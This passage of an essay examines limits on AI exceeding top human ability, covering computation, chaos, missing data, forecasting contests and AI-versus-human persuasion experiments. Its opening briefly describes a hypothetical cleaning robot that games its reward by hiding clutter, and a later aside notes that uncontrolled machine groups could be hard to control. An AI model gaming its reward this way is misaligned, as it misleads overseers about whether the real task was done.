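A measured result can also be a poor substitute for the real goal. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might hide things in the wrong cupboards. It could score higher than any human cleaner and still clean worse. The designers would have to notice the problem and correct the reward, so human judgement would again limit the result.

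The case for a lasting method ceiling is therefore strongest in fields such as philosophy, where it is hard to think of a measurable result that could replace expert judgement. Even there, the limit would be the best work that experts can recognize, which may be well above the best they can produce.

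## Limits set by computation, physics and unpredictability

Better training cannot take machines far past the best people if no mind can think much better than people do. David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues for something close to this in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He thinks people can already understand anything that can be understood, so a machine might think faster than people but could never have a thought they could not understand.

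### Deutsch's universal explainers

A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, so any universal computer can do whatever another can. A phone, for example, could work through every step of a supercomputer's weather forecast, given enough time and storage. Deutsch reasons that thinking is a form of computation and that brains are universal, so people can think anything a machine can unless they run short of speed or memory. Technology can supply both. People have extended their memories with writing for thousands of years, and he expects the hardware that speeds up machines to speed up human thought as well.

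The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that computers will make up for any lack of speed or memory, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. Any other limit would mean that part of the world cannot be explained to us at all, and he considers that claim no better than believing in the supernatural. In an interview, Patel's *David Deutsch*, he also rejects the idea that other minds might have special equipment. He says a specialized part of a brain only sends signals and adjusts chemicals, so an artificial part that computed the same signals could give its ability to someone who lacked it.

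*How Smart Are Humans?*, an online essay that its writer labels free speculation, suggests that humans may be only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates. They may owe the rest of their lead to language, which lets each generation build on the last. If a species either has this kind of language or lacks it, the gain can come only once, and machines might become geniuses but nothing far beyond that. The essay thus offers a reason to doubt the common view that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a sign that another could open above humans.

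Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who conducted the interview, asked whether the village idiot could have created the theory of quantum computing. He pointed out that more than a fifth of Americans in a literacy survey could not do tasks as basic as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, such people have the hardware but lack knowledge and a culture that would help them acquire it. Patel then raised identical twins, whose IQ scores are strongly correlated even when they grow up in different families. Deutsch suggested that the twins share some unnoticed trait, perhaps in their appearance, that leads both families to treat them alike.

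Comparisons between siblings cannot rule this out, because a gene could affect a child's score through a trait that changes how parents respond to the child. But nobody has identified such a trait, and the lower scores of people with more protein-damaging variants are easier to explain if those variants affect the brain. So it is hard to believe that healthy people differ only in what they have learned. Even if they do, Deutsch's claim covers only which ideas people can eventually reach, not how long they would take.

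### What can be computed in the time available

A phone and a supercomputer are both universal computers, but the phone would take much longer than a day to compute tomorrow's weather forecast. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues against treating efficiency as merely practical. The differences in computing time that complexity theorists study are usually so large that he regards them as differences in kind.

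Deutsch himself mentioned the travelling salesman problem to Patel and conceded that many cases of it would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Thirty cities allow about 4.4 × 10³⁰ round trips, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 140 trillion years to check them all.

A better method finds the best routes through small groups of cities and then reuses those results for larger groups. For *n* cities, it takes roughly *n*² × 2ⁿ steps. That is about a trillion for 30 cities, which the same computer can finish in about 16 minutes. A person with pencil and paper could follow the same method, but would need about 30,000 years at one step a second.

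Deutsch could reply that the person should use the computer. Some readers in the online discussion object that the person would then have the answer without understanding it, since people can follow instructions without knowing what they are for. One says that as a small child they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of formal logic, but would have had no idea why they were doing it.

This objection only partly succeeds, because Deutsch does not claim that running a program is the same as explaining. But he then needs a separate reason to believe that people can explain everything, because the universality of computers does not provide one. Another reader in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* points out that if there were an idea people could not think of, they could not check for it, because checking would require thinking of it.

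Patel also doubts that brains can easily gain speed and memory. A fast computer on a desk does not make its owner think faster, and the owner still has to read its output, as mathematicians do with OpenAI's manuscripts.

Conclusion B, that machines can exceed the level of the best people, does not depend on who is right about universality. If a machine found in an afternoon an explanation that the best scientist would have needed 500 years to find, it would be superhuman at finding explanations, even if the scientist could understand the explanation perfectly after reading it.

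### Small returns from search and measurement

Extra computing power sometimes buys surprisingly little. Suppose a program examines every possible line of play in a game that offers 30 moves at each turn. Looking *d* moves ahead means examining about 30^*d* positions, so a computer that is *F* times as fast can look further ahead by

log *F* / log 30

moves, counting each player's moves separately. For a thousandfold increase in speed, this is 3 / 1.48, or about two moves. A millionfold increase adds about four.

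Seeing only two moves further ahead can still greatly improve a chess program's results. At Grace's estimate of 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware, a thousandfold increase (about ten doublings) adds 300 to 600 points to the program's rating. The faster program should then score between 85 and 97 per cent against its slower copy. The Elo estimate comes from programs that use shortcuts, which let them see further than the formula allows.

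Programs can also avoid much of the search. Deutsch writes that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining their attention to promising lines of play. He leaves out faster computers, which also contributed a good deal, but he is right that selective search matters. The poor return comes from brute-force search, so it limits that method and not how well a machine can play.

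The limits on predicting chaotic systems are harder to overcome, because small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, an error needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings to grow tenfold. Measuring ten times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by about 6.6 days, and measuring a hundred times more precisely by about 13.

The number of readings needed rises much faster than the length of the forecast. If forecasters gain precision by averaging independent readings, they need 100 times as many readings to become ten times as precise. Extending the forecast by 20 days would take about a million times as many readings. A more intelligent forecaster could choose better places to measure, but could not make the errors grow more slowly.

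### Sotala on the limits of prediction

Some writers conclude from this kind of arithmetic that intelligence is of little use beyond a certain point. Responding to their argument in 2017, Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but points out that people need not be close to them. A national weather service faces the same chaos as someone who predicts the weather by looking out of the window, but its forecasts are much better.

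Sotala looks at how people become experts to judge how much room is left. He draws on research that attributes expertise mainly to good mental representations, which let experts recognize situations that beginners have to reason through. In one case, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because a kitchen fire was too hot and too quiet and did not respond to water. The floor then collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about, and he at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

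People acquire such representations through practice with feedback, but some professions offer little of it. Sotala reproduces a list by the researcher James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants are among the experts who perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers are among those who perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right.

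Poor human performance can therefore have different causes. Parole officers may rarely hear what became of the people released, and a machine that learned from millions of complete records might do much better. Stockbrokers may do poorly because other traders have already acted on the public information, and most of the remaining error may be irreducible. A machine that uses the same news as everyone else may have very little room to do better than they do.

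Sotala expects machines to substantially outperform people in two parts of expertise: simulating what would happen and recognizing patterns. Chaos may also limit action less than it limits prediction. A ship's captain who gets a new forecast every morning can change course as needed without knowing next month's weather.

### Data that nobody has

Two economists make a related argument about information. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss problems that remain however large a sample grows. They give the example of an American election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people approached had responded. If *r* is the response rate, *s* the support among respondents and *u* the support among everyone else, the true level of support is

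*rs* + (1 − *r*)*u*

The poll measures *r* and *s* but not *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The true figure could therefore be anywhere between 0.7 and 99.4 per cent. Polling another million people in the same way would not narrow this range, because most of them would not respond either.

Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that, within each demographic group, people who do not respond resemble those who do. A weaker assumption gives a range, which is less precise but more believable. If support among respondents and non-respondents differs by at most five percentage points, the true figure lies between about 49.5 and 59.3 per cent. Medicine has the same problem, since nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another. Random assignment helps, but some patients drop out of trials or do not take their assigned drug.

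Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI will handle missing data better than people do. The published machine-learning methods they found mostly fill the gaps by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, as human researchers often do. Dominitz and Manski concede that a future kind of AI might find an approach that people cannot yet imagine.

No amount of intelligence can extract information that the data do not contain. But if so many researchers rely on assumptions they cannot justify, most must fall some way short of what their data allow. A machine that reliably chose defensible assumptions would do better. It could also look for other kinds of data, such as official records on the people who did not respond.

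Dominitz and Manski define intelligence as the ability to form a realistic view of what might be true, and they regard faster calculation as a tool that people use. By that definition, a machine could do many jobs better than anyone alive without being more intelligent than people.

### Kelly's objection to unlimited intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objects in *The AI Cargo Cult* that people who expect superhuman AI assume without evidence that intelligence can grow forever. He expects intelligence to be finite because, as far as science knows, temperature, space, time and speed all are. He asks what evidence we have that human intelligence is not already at or near the maximum.

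Kelly is probably right that intelligence has a limit, but this does not tell us where the limit is. Speed has a limit too, the speed of light, which is about 25 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter. CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from a technology policy centre at Princeton University, replies that a superintelligence only has to outperform people, not be unlimited. Chess and Go programs are evidence that the limit is above human ability in those two games, and the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture is some evidence that it is in mathematics too.

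Kelly accepts that machines beat people at particular kinds of thinking, but he denies that one machine could beat them at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose device cannot outperform specialized ones. These trade-offs are real, but a general system can use specialized tools. It can run the chess engine Stockfish when it needs a move, just as people use calculators. CITP draws a comparison with baseball, where a professional centre fielder runs, throws and hits better than an amateur, although these are different skills.

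### How much room hardware and software have left

Physics sets a minimum for the energy that ordinary computing uses. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a figure known as Landauer's limit. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses up to 700 watts to do about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. On the rough assumption that each operation erases 1,000 bits, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, and the chip uses more than 200,000 times as much.

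At that minimum, a computer running on 20 watts, about what a brain uses, could do the work of nearly 7,000 of these chips. Designs that avoid erasing information could in principle use even less energy per operation. Engineers may never get close to the minimum, but it puts the physical ceiling far above today's hardware.

Companies can also build more chips until they run out of energy. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 50,000 times as much power as the world's power stations generate. Capturing all of it would mean covering the planet with solar panels, so the practical limit is much lower. Politics and cost will probably limit computing long before physics does.

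The room for better software is harder to estimate. Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do, which suggests that learning from much less data is possible. The comparison is rough, because children also learn from what they see and do. Every learning task must need some minimum amount of computation, but, as *How Smart Are Humans?* points out, nobody knows what that minimum is or how close the brain comes to it.

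In 2025 work for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson similarly divided the question into software, chip technology and chip production. He estimated, with great uncertainty, that each could improve by several factors of ten before reaching its effective limit.

These estimates measure computing power, and ability may rise much more slowly than computing power does. A 200,000-fold increase in speed would let the brute-force program look fewer than four moves further ahead. Physical limits leave plenty of room for machines to exceed human ability, but how far they can exceed it depends on their methods and on the task.

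### Human-quality thought at machine speed

Even if the quality of thought did have a ceiling at the level of the best people, speed, memory and the number of copies would not. *Are human brains universal*, another online essay, similarly holds that human civilization as a whole could solve the same problems as a superintelligence, only less efficiently.

One reader of *How Smart Are Humans?* imagines a genius running at 10,000 times human speed on 10,000 times as many processors. A 40-year career would take about 35 hours, and ten thousand copies would do 100 million years of thinking in a year. No such system exists, but it would far outdo any person or university at work that depends mainly on hours of thought, such as checking a long proof or searching a large program for faults.

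Universities need decades to train an outstanding surgeon or mathematician, and few students become as good as the best teacher. Developers could copy their best AI system, with everything it had learned, in minutes. Each copy could have expert knowledge of every field, so it might notice links between fields, such as chemistry and law, that no one person knows enough to see.

10,000 copies of one expert are less useful than 10,000 different experts, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If a problem required an idea that no copy could produce, adding more copies would not help. Developers would have to train the copies differently or let them learn from different experiences.

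Experiments would hold the copies back too. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence slows progress. He points out that cells grow at their own pace, and that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Suppose a medical project takes ten years, two for thinking and eight for four trials run one after another. Instant thinking would save only two years. Skipping two of the trials through better judgement would save four. However, speed can partly make up for weaker judgement, because a fast team can spend the equivalent of centuries planning each trial.

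With such a cap on quality, conclusion B would still hold for many tasks, though not for those that need a single idea beyond the best person's ability. Conclusion C, that machines will pass the best people soon after reaching the average, would be less certain. *How Smart Are Humans?* argues that machines can improve themselves dramatically on fixed hardware only if their first designs are far from the best possible. Otherwise, their progress will depend on memory, data and processors, which people could ration. Another reader replies that a large group of such machines would be about as hard to control as one superintelligent machine. But even an uncontrolled group would need chips and electricity, and the factories and power stations that supply them take years to build.

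## Trials against the best people in forecasting and persuasion

If people already do a task about as well as it can be done, more chips and electricity would not help machines outperform them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that forecasting and persuasion are two such tasks. They predict that AI will be unable to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

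Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing. They accept that machines dramatically outperform people at chess, which they attribute to human slowness, but they think few real-world tasks depend so heavily on speed. They argue that much of the error in forecasting and persuasion is irreducible and that people already perform near the limit, so even a far more capable system would do little better.

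They do not say how large a lead would prove them wrong. They are also unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience or poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.) So a machine that won only because it was better calibrated might not be evidence against their view.

### How much a perfect forecaster could gain

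Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 (0.3²) if it happens and 0.49 (0.7²) if it does not. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

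*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

No forecaster can reduce the first part, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. When the true chance is 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22. Someone who knows nothing and says 50 per cent has an expected score of 0.25.

Luck can easily hide a lead of 0.01. On each of these questions, the person who says 60 per cent scores 0.07 worse than the perfect forecaster if the event happens, and 0.13 better if it does not. The expected lead would reach twice its standard error, which is roughly where statisticians start to rule out chance, after about 340 questions.

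However, 0.21 is the limit only for forecasters who cannot learn more about the events. If careful research could divide these events into two equal groups, one with a 95 per cent chance of happening and the other with a 45 per cent chance, a forecaster who did the research would expect a score of about 0.15. That improvement is about six times as large as the gain from correcting 60 per cent to 70. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on trained people having already found most of the useful information.

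### Superforecasters and ForecastBench

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project asked volunteers to forecast world events and called the best of them superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Regular forecasters were therefore well short of the best accuracy possible. Some professionals probably are too, since the list of experts that Sotala reproduces includes intelligence analysts among the poor performers. But the comparison does not show how much better than superforecasters a forecaster could be.

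Claims that language models can beat superforecasters used to rest on questions about past events, where a model may find the answer during its research. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt those claims. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids the problem by asking about events that have not happened yet. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and others are generated automatically from databases of things like share prices, according to Epoch AI.

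In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the startup Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time. On market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before. This was sooner than superforecasters had expected. Their median prediction in a February 2026 report was that AI would beat ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

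The institute says the results are more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and these estimates become less reliable over time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises stronger objections in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project's experiments had found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the test has only yes-or-no questions. The company has a commercial reason to defend superforecasters, but it is right about teams. Narayanan and Kapoor specifically mention teams in their prediction,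 so AI parity with people working alone does not refute it.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. The company says superforecasters beat both the market and an AI system on American interest rates in September 2025, when they were certain of a cut and the market put the chance in the low 90s. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because being right put them about 0.006 ahead on the Brier score of someone who said 92 per cent, while being wrong would have put them about 0.15 behind.

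In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by August had clearly beaten the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This could be because the price already reflected nearly everything anyone could know, because the best entrants mostly followed the price, or because there were too few questions to detect a small lead.

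If market prices were already as accurate as forecasts can get, traders could profit only by luck. Hindustan Times reports that the startup FutureSearch had made 6 per cent since June by betting $100,000 on its AI's forecasts, and that a developer at another startup, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return was the sixth best in the history of Kalshi, the market where he traded, so it is weak evidence of what a typical AI trader can earn. FutureSearch's 6 per cent gain in one summer could also be luck.

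### Bots against professionals

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Its tests are a better check on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction than ForecastBench, because people and AI programs forecast the same new questions in the same months. Ten professionals compete against the ten best AI programs, or bots, which cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines each side's forecasts, usually by taking the median, so the professionals are a team only in that their forecasts are pooled.

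The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome was about 82 per cent of the probability the professionals gave it. In four tests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the bots scored between −8.9 and −20. In early 2026, they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, as Wilson (2026) reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of those questions, according to Metaculus, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

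The bots scored −0.26 in the summer test, a result that Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes as far from statistically significant. The uncertainty is large enough that either side could actually be about six points better. Individual professionals did better against individual bots, with nine of the ten beating every bot in early 2026 and four doing so in the summer.

Two near-ties in a row could mean that the task has a ceiling, or that the bots were improving steadily and happened to be passing the professionals in 2026. If the bots stay level with the professionals for several more seasons while AI improves at other work, a ceiling will become the better explanation.

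AI has also won an open contest with hundreds of entrants. On 5 September 2026, a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other bots came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions covered about four months and included the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one ship's passengers. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the truth for longest.

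The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. News reports gave the order of finish but not the points, so it is hard to say how close the contest was. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and whoever finishes first among hundreds of forecasters has usually been lucky as well as skilful. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

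A year earlier, that writer had doubted that language models could compete with the best forecasters. He now thinks judgement matters less than he had supposed, because people use it partly as a substitute for analysis they don't have time to do. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take him a week. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which few of its human rivals could have done. Research of this kind lowered the expected score from 0.21 to 0.15 in the example above, and it gives a reason to think people are further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

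People may still be ahead on harder kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on these conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions, and that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought the best superforecasters still had the lead. Few people have tested AI on forecasts several years ahead, because the answers take so long to arrive.

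AI has therefore roughly matched top forecasters on short-term questions but has not meaningfully surpassed them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, lists their claims about forecasting and persuasion among predictions that have already been falsified or soon will be. The forecasting claim has not been falsified yet.

### Debate champions and canvassers

AI has a clear lead in persuasion in at least one setting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first released in June and later revised) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted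 with an AI about something other than politics. The table shows how much further each group of persuaders moved opinions than the control conversations did.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
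| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points, depending on the study. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies that everyone argued for, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000.

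Before the champion debaters were coached, AI led them by 4.6 points, more than their own 3.6-point lead over members of the public. The highest estimate for any individual persuader was 9.9 points, four points below the average AI conversation.

These individual estimates are cautious because the researchers pulled each one towards its group's average to allow for luck. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's average. If everyone had been as persuasive as AI, chance would have produced about 16. The study may still have missed the best human persuaders, since it did not include experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians, and all the conversations were between strangers.

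The effects also faded with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was too small to detect. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points.

### Why AI was more persuasive

The researchers attribute AI's lead mainly to the amount of information it could provide. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

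Slowing AI down also reduced the number of factual claims it made in a conversation, from about 37 to 12. Across the different groups of people and versions of AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. AI may therefore have beaten the debaters simply by making more arguments, without making better ones.

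The experiment does not fully separate the effect of speed from that of quantity, because the slowed version had to write less as well as wait longer. It also doesn't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little more, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing, or long lists might look impressive.

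The debaters had eight hours of coaching, which gave them a chance to copy the AI's methods. They practised against it and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still had to type every word, but they made 54 per cent more factual claims than before. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

This is a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard speed as irrelevant to most real-world work. In text conversations, AI's large lead apparently came entirely from speed. But Narayanan and Kapoor also allow people simple tools, and participants in the experiment could not copy and paste. This kept people from using AI-generated text, but it also stopped the debaters from preparing paragraphs in advance. A team with a good file of prepared arguments might close much of the gap.

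### Giving money away

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

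Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and AI about 21 pence more. The ratio of about three to one is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. AI's lead of nearly 15 pence is more reliable, with a margin of error of about 3 pence. Most of the lead came from larger gifts, although AI also raised the share of people who gave anything by six percentage points. About four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor AI had a detectable effect on a new donation.

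The AI's lead over these canvassers was large, but fundraisers often work face to face, where a speaker's presence and manner may matter more. The stakes were also very small.

Measuring changes in opinions or donations doesn't test the prediction that Narayanan and Kapoor made about persuasion. People give up nothing when they change their minds about a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. By that standard, giving away part of a £1 bonus is not acting against one's self-interest. A direct test would have to compare how well AI and trained persuaders with their usual tools can get people to do something they would normally refuse, such as accepting the smaller of two payments with nothing in return.

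## How surveys and forecasting models treat the step past human level

Conclusion C, that machines will pass the best people soon after reaching the average, is about machines that don't exist yet. Contests against forecasters and debaters test current machines, so much of the discussion relies on judgement. Researchers have asked AI experts what they expect, and forecasters have built models that estimate dates from a few measurements and many guesses.

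### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In one question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist and estimate how likely it is that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" will exist within two years of HLMI, and within thirty.

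In 2016, the median answers were 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within thirty. In 2022, they were 10 and 60 per cent. If the chance were the same every year, 10 per cent within two years would imply about 79 per cent within thirty (1 − 0.9¹⁵). Respondents therefore put more weight on the first two years, relative to the full thirty, than a constant chance would, as we would expect if they thought machines would either improve quickly or meet an obstacle.

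The wording makes these numbers hard to interpret. HLMI is already better than human workers at every task, so respondents start by assuming much of what conclusion B claims. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also explains "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine that drafted contracts as well as the best lawyer for a hundredth of the price would count. The 60 per cent therefore doesn't measure how likely researchers think minds far above the best human are.

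AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated nearly all the questions from earlier surveys, including whether machine intelligence will make technology improve dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast. The median respondent gave this a 20 per cent chance within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and an 80 per cent chance within thirty, the same as in 2016 and 2022. Respondents were less sure about an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does most research speeds up progress more than tenfold in under five years. Of 299 people, 29 per cent thought the argument likely to be right and 47 per cent thought it unlikely.

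Their expectations about when HLMI will arrive changed much more. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts put the chance of HLMI at 50 per cent.

| Survey taken in | Respondents | Machines better at every task | Machines able to do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

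*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but collected the answers in December 2024, before models won gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad or disproved the unit-distance conjecture. The earlier surveys are mainly useful as a record of how opinion has changed.

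The forecasts in the last two columns of the table should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks. In the 2024 survey they are 56 years apart. Respondents also differed by region in 2016, when Asian researchers expected HLMI in 30 years and North Americans in 74. Forecasts that vary by decades with the wording of the question or the region of the respondents are poor evidence of when AI will reach these milestones.

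We also don't know whether the people who replied are typical. The response rate was 21 per cent in 2016. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a rate of 10 per cent if people invited by mistake are included. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their work. Those researchers know the most about the newest systems, though they have a financial interest in rapid progress.

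Two older polls used the word "superintelligence". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts expected it less than 30 years after human-level AI. However, 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on general AI, and this group tended to expect it sooner. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni polled Fellows of a leading AI society, whose answers appear in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25, and 25 per cent never, so a substantial minority rejected B. The poll gives very little evidence about C, because Etzioni counted the years from the date of the poll. A Fellow who expected human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later would have chosen "more than 25 years".

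### Definitions based on percentiles

Forecasters' estimates of how long the step past human level will take depend on where they place human level. "Levels of AGI", by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines several levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work. The levels are based on a system's performance and generality (*On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th (*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, 2024). The level above these is "superhuman".

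The comparison is with people who have the skill, so a competent translation system must match the median translator, not the median adult. A great deal of ability can still lie above the 99th percentile, as it does among Codeforces programmers. In a profession with a million members whose skill follows a bell curve, the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the median and the best person is about 4.75 above it. A system that has just reached the virtuoso level, the 99th percentile, is therefore only about halfway from the median to the best person, and less than halfway if the distribution has a heavy tail.

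*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AI reaches this level before 2100, the median expert expected it to do so by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. No human comes close to this standard, because nobody is an excellent lawyer, accountant, programmer and historian at once. But in a profession of a million people, 100,000 could still be better than an AI that meets it, so such an AI might not support B in any single occupation.

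Other definitions set lower thresholds. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult and scores it from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent means AGI, so the score can't measure how far a machine is above people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That would show the spread of human performance, but the sample would probably include few people near the top of any profession. Forecasters should expect a longer wait for superhuman machines if they count from one of these lower thresholds than if they count from the 90th percentile of professionals.

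### The gap between a median and a top researcher

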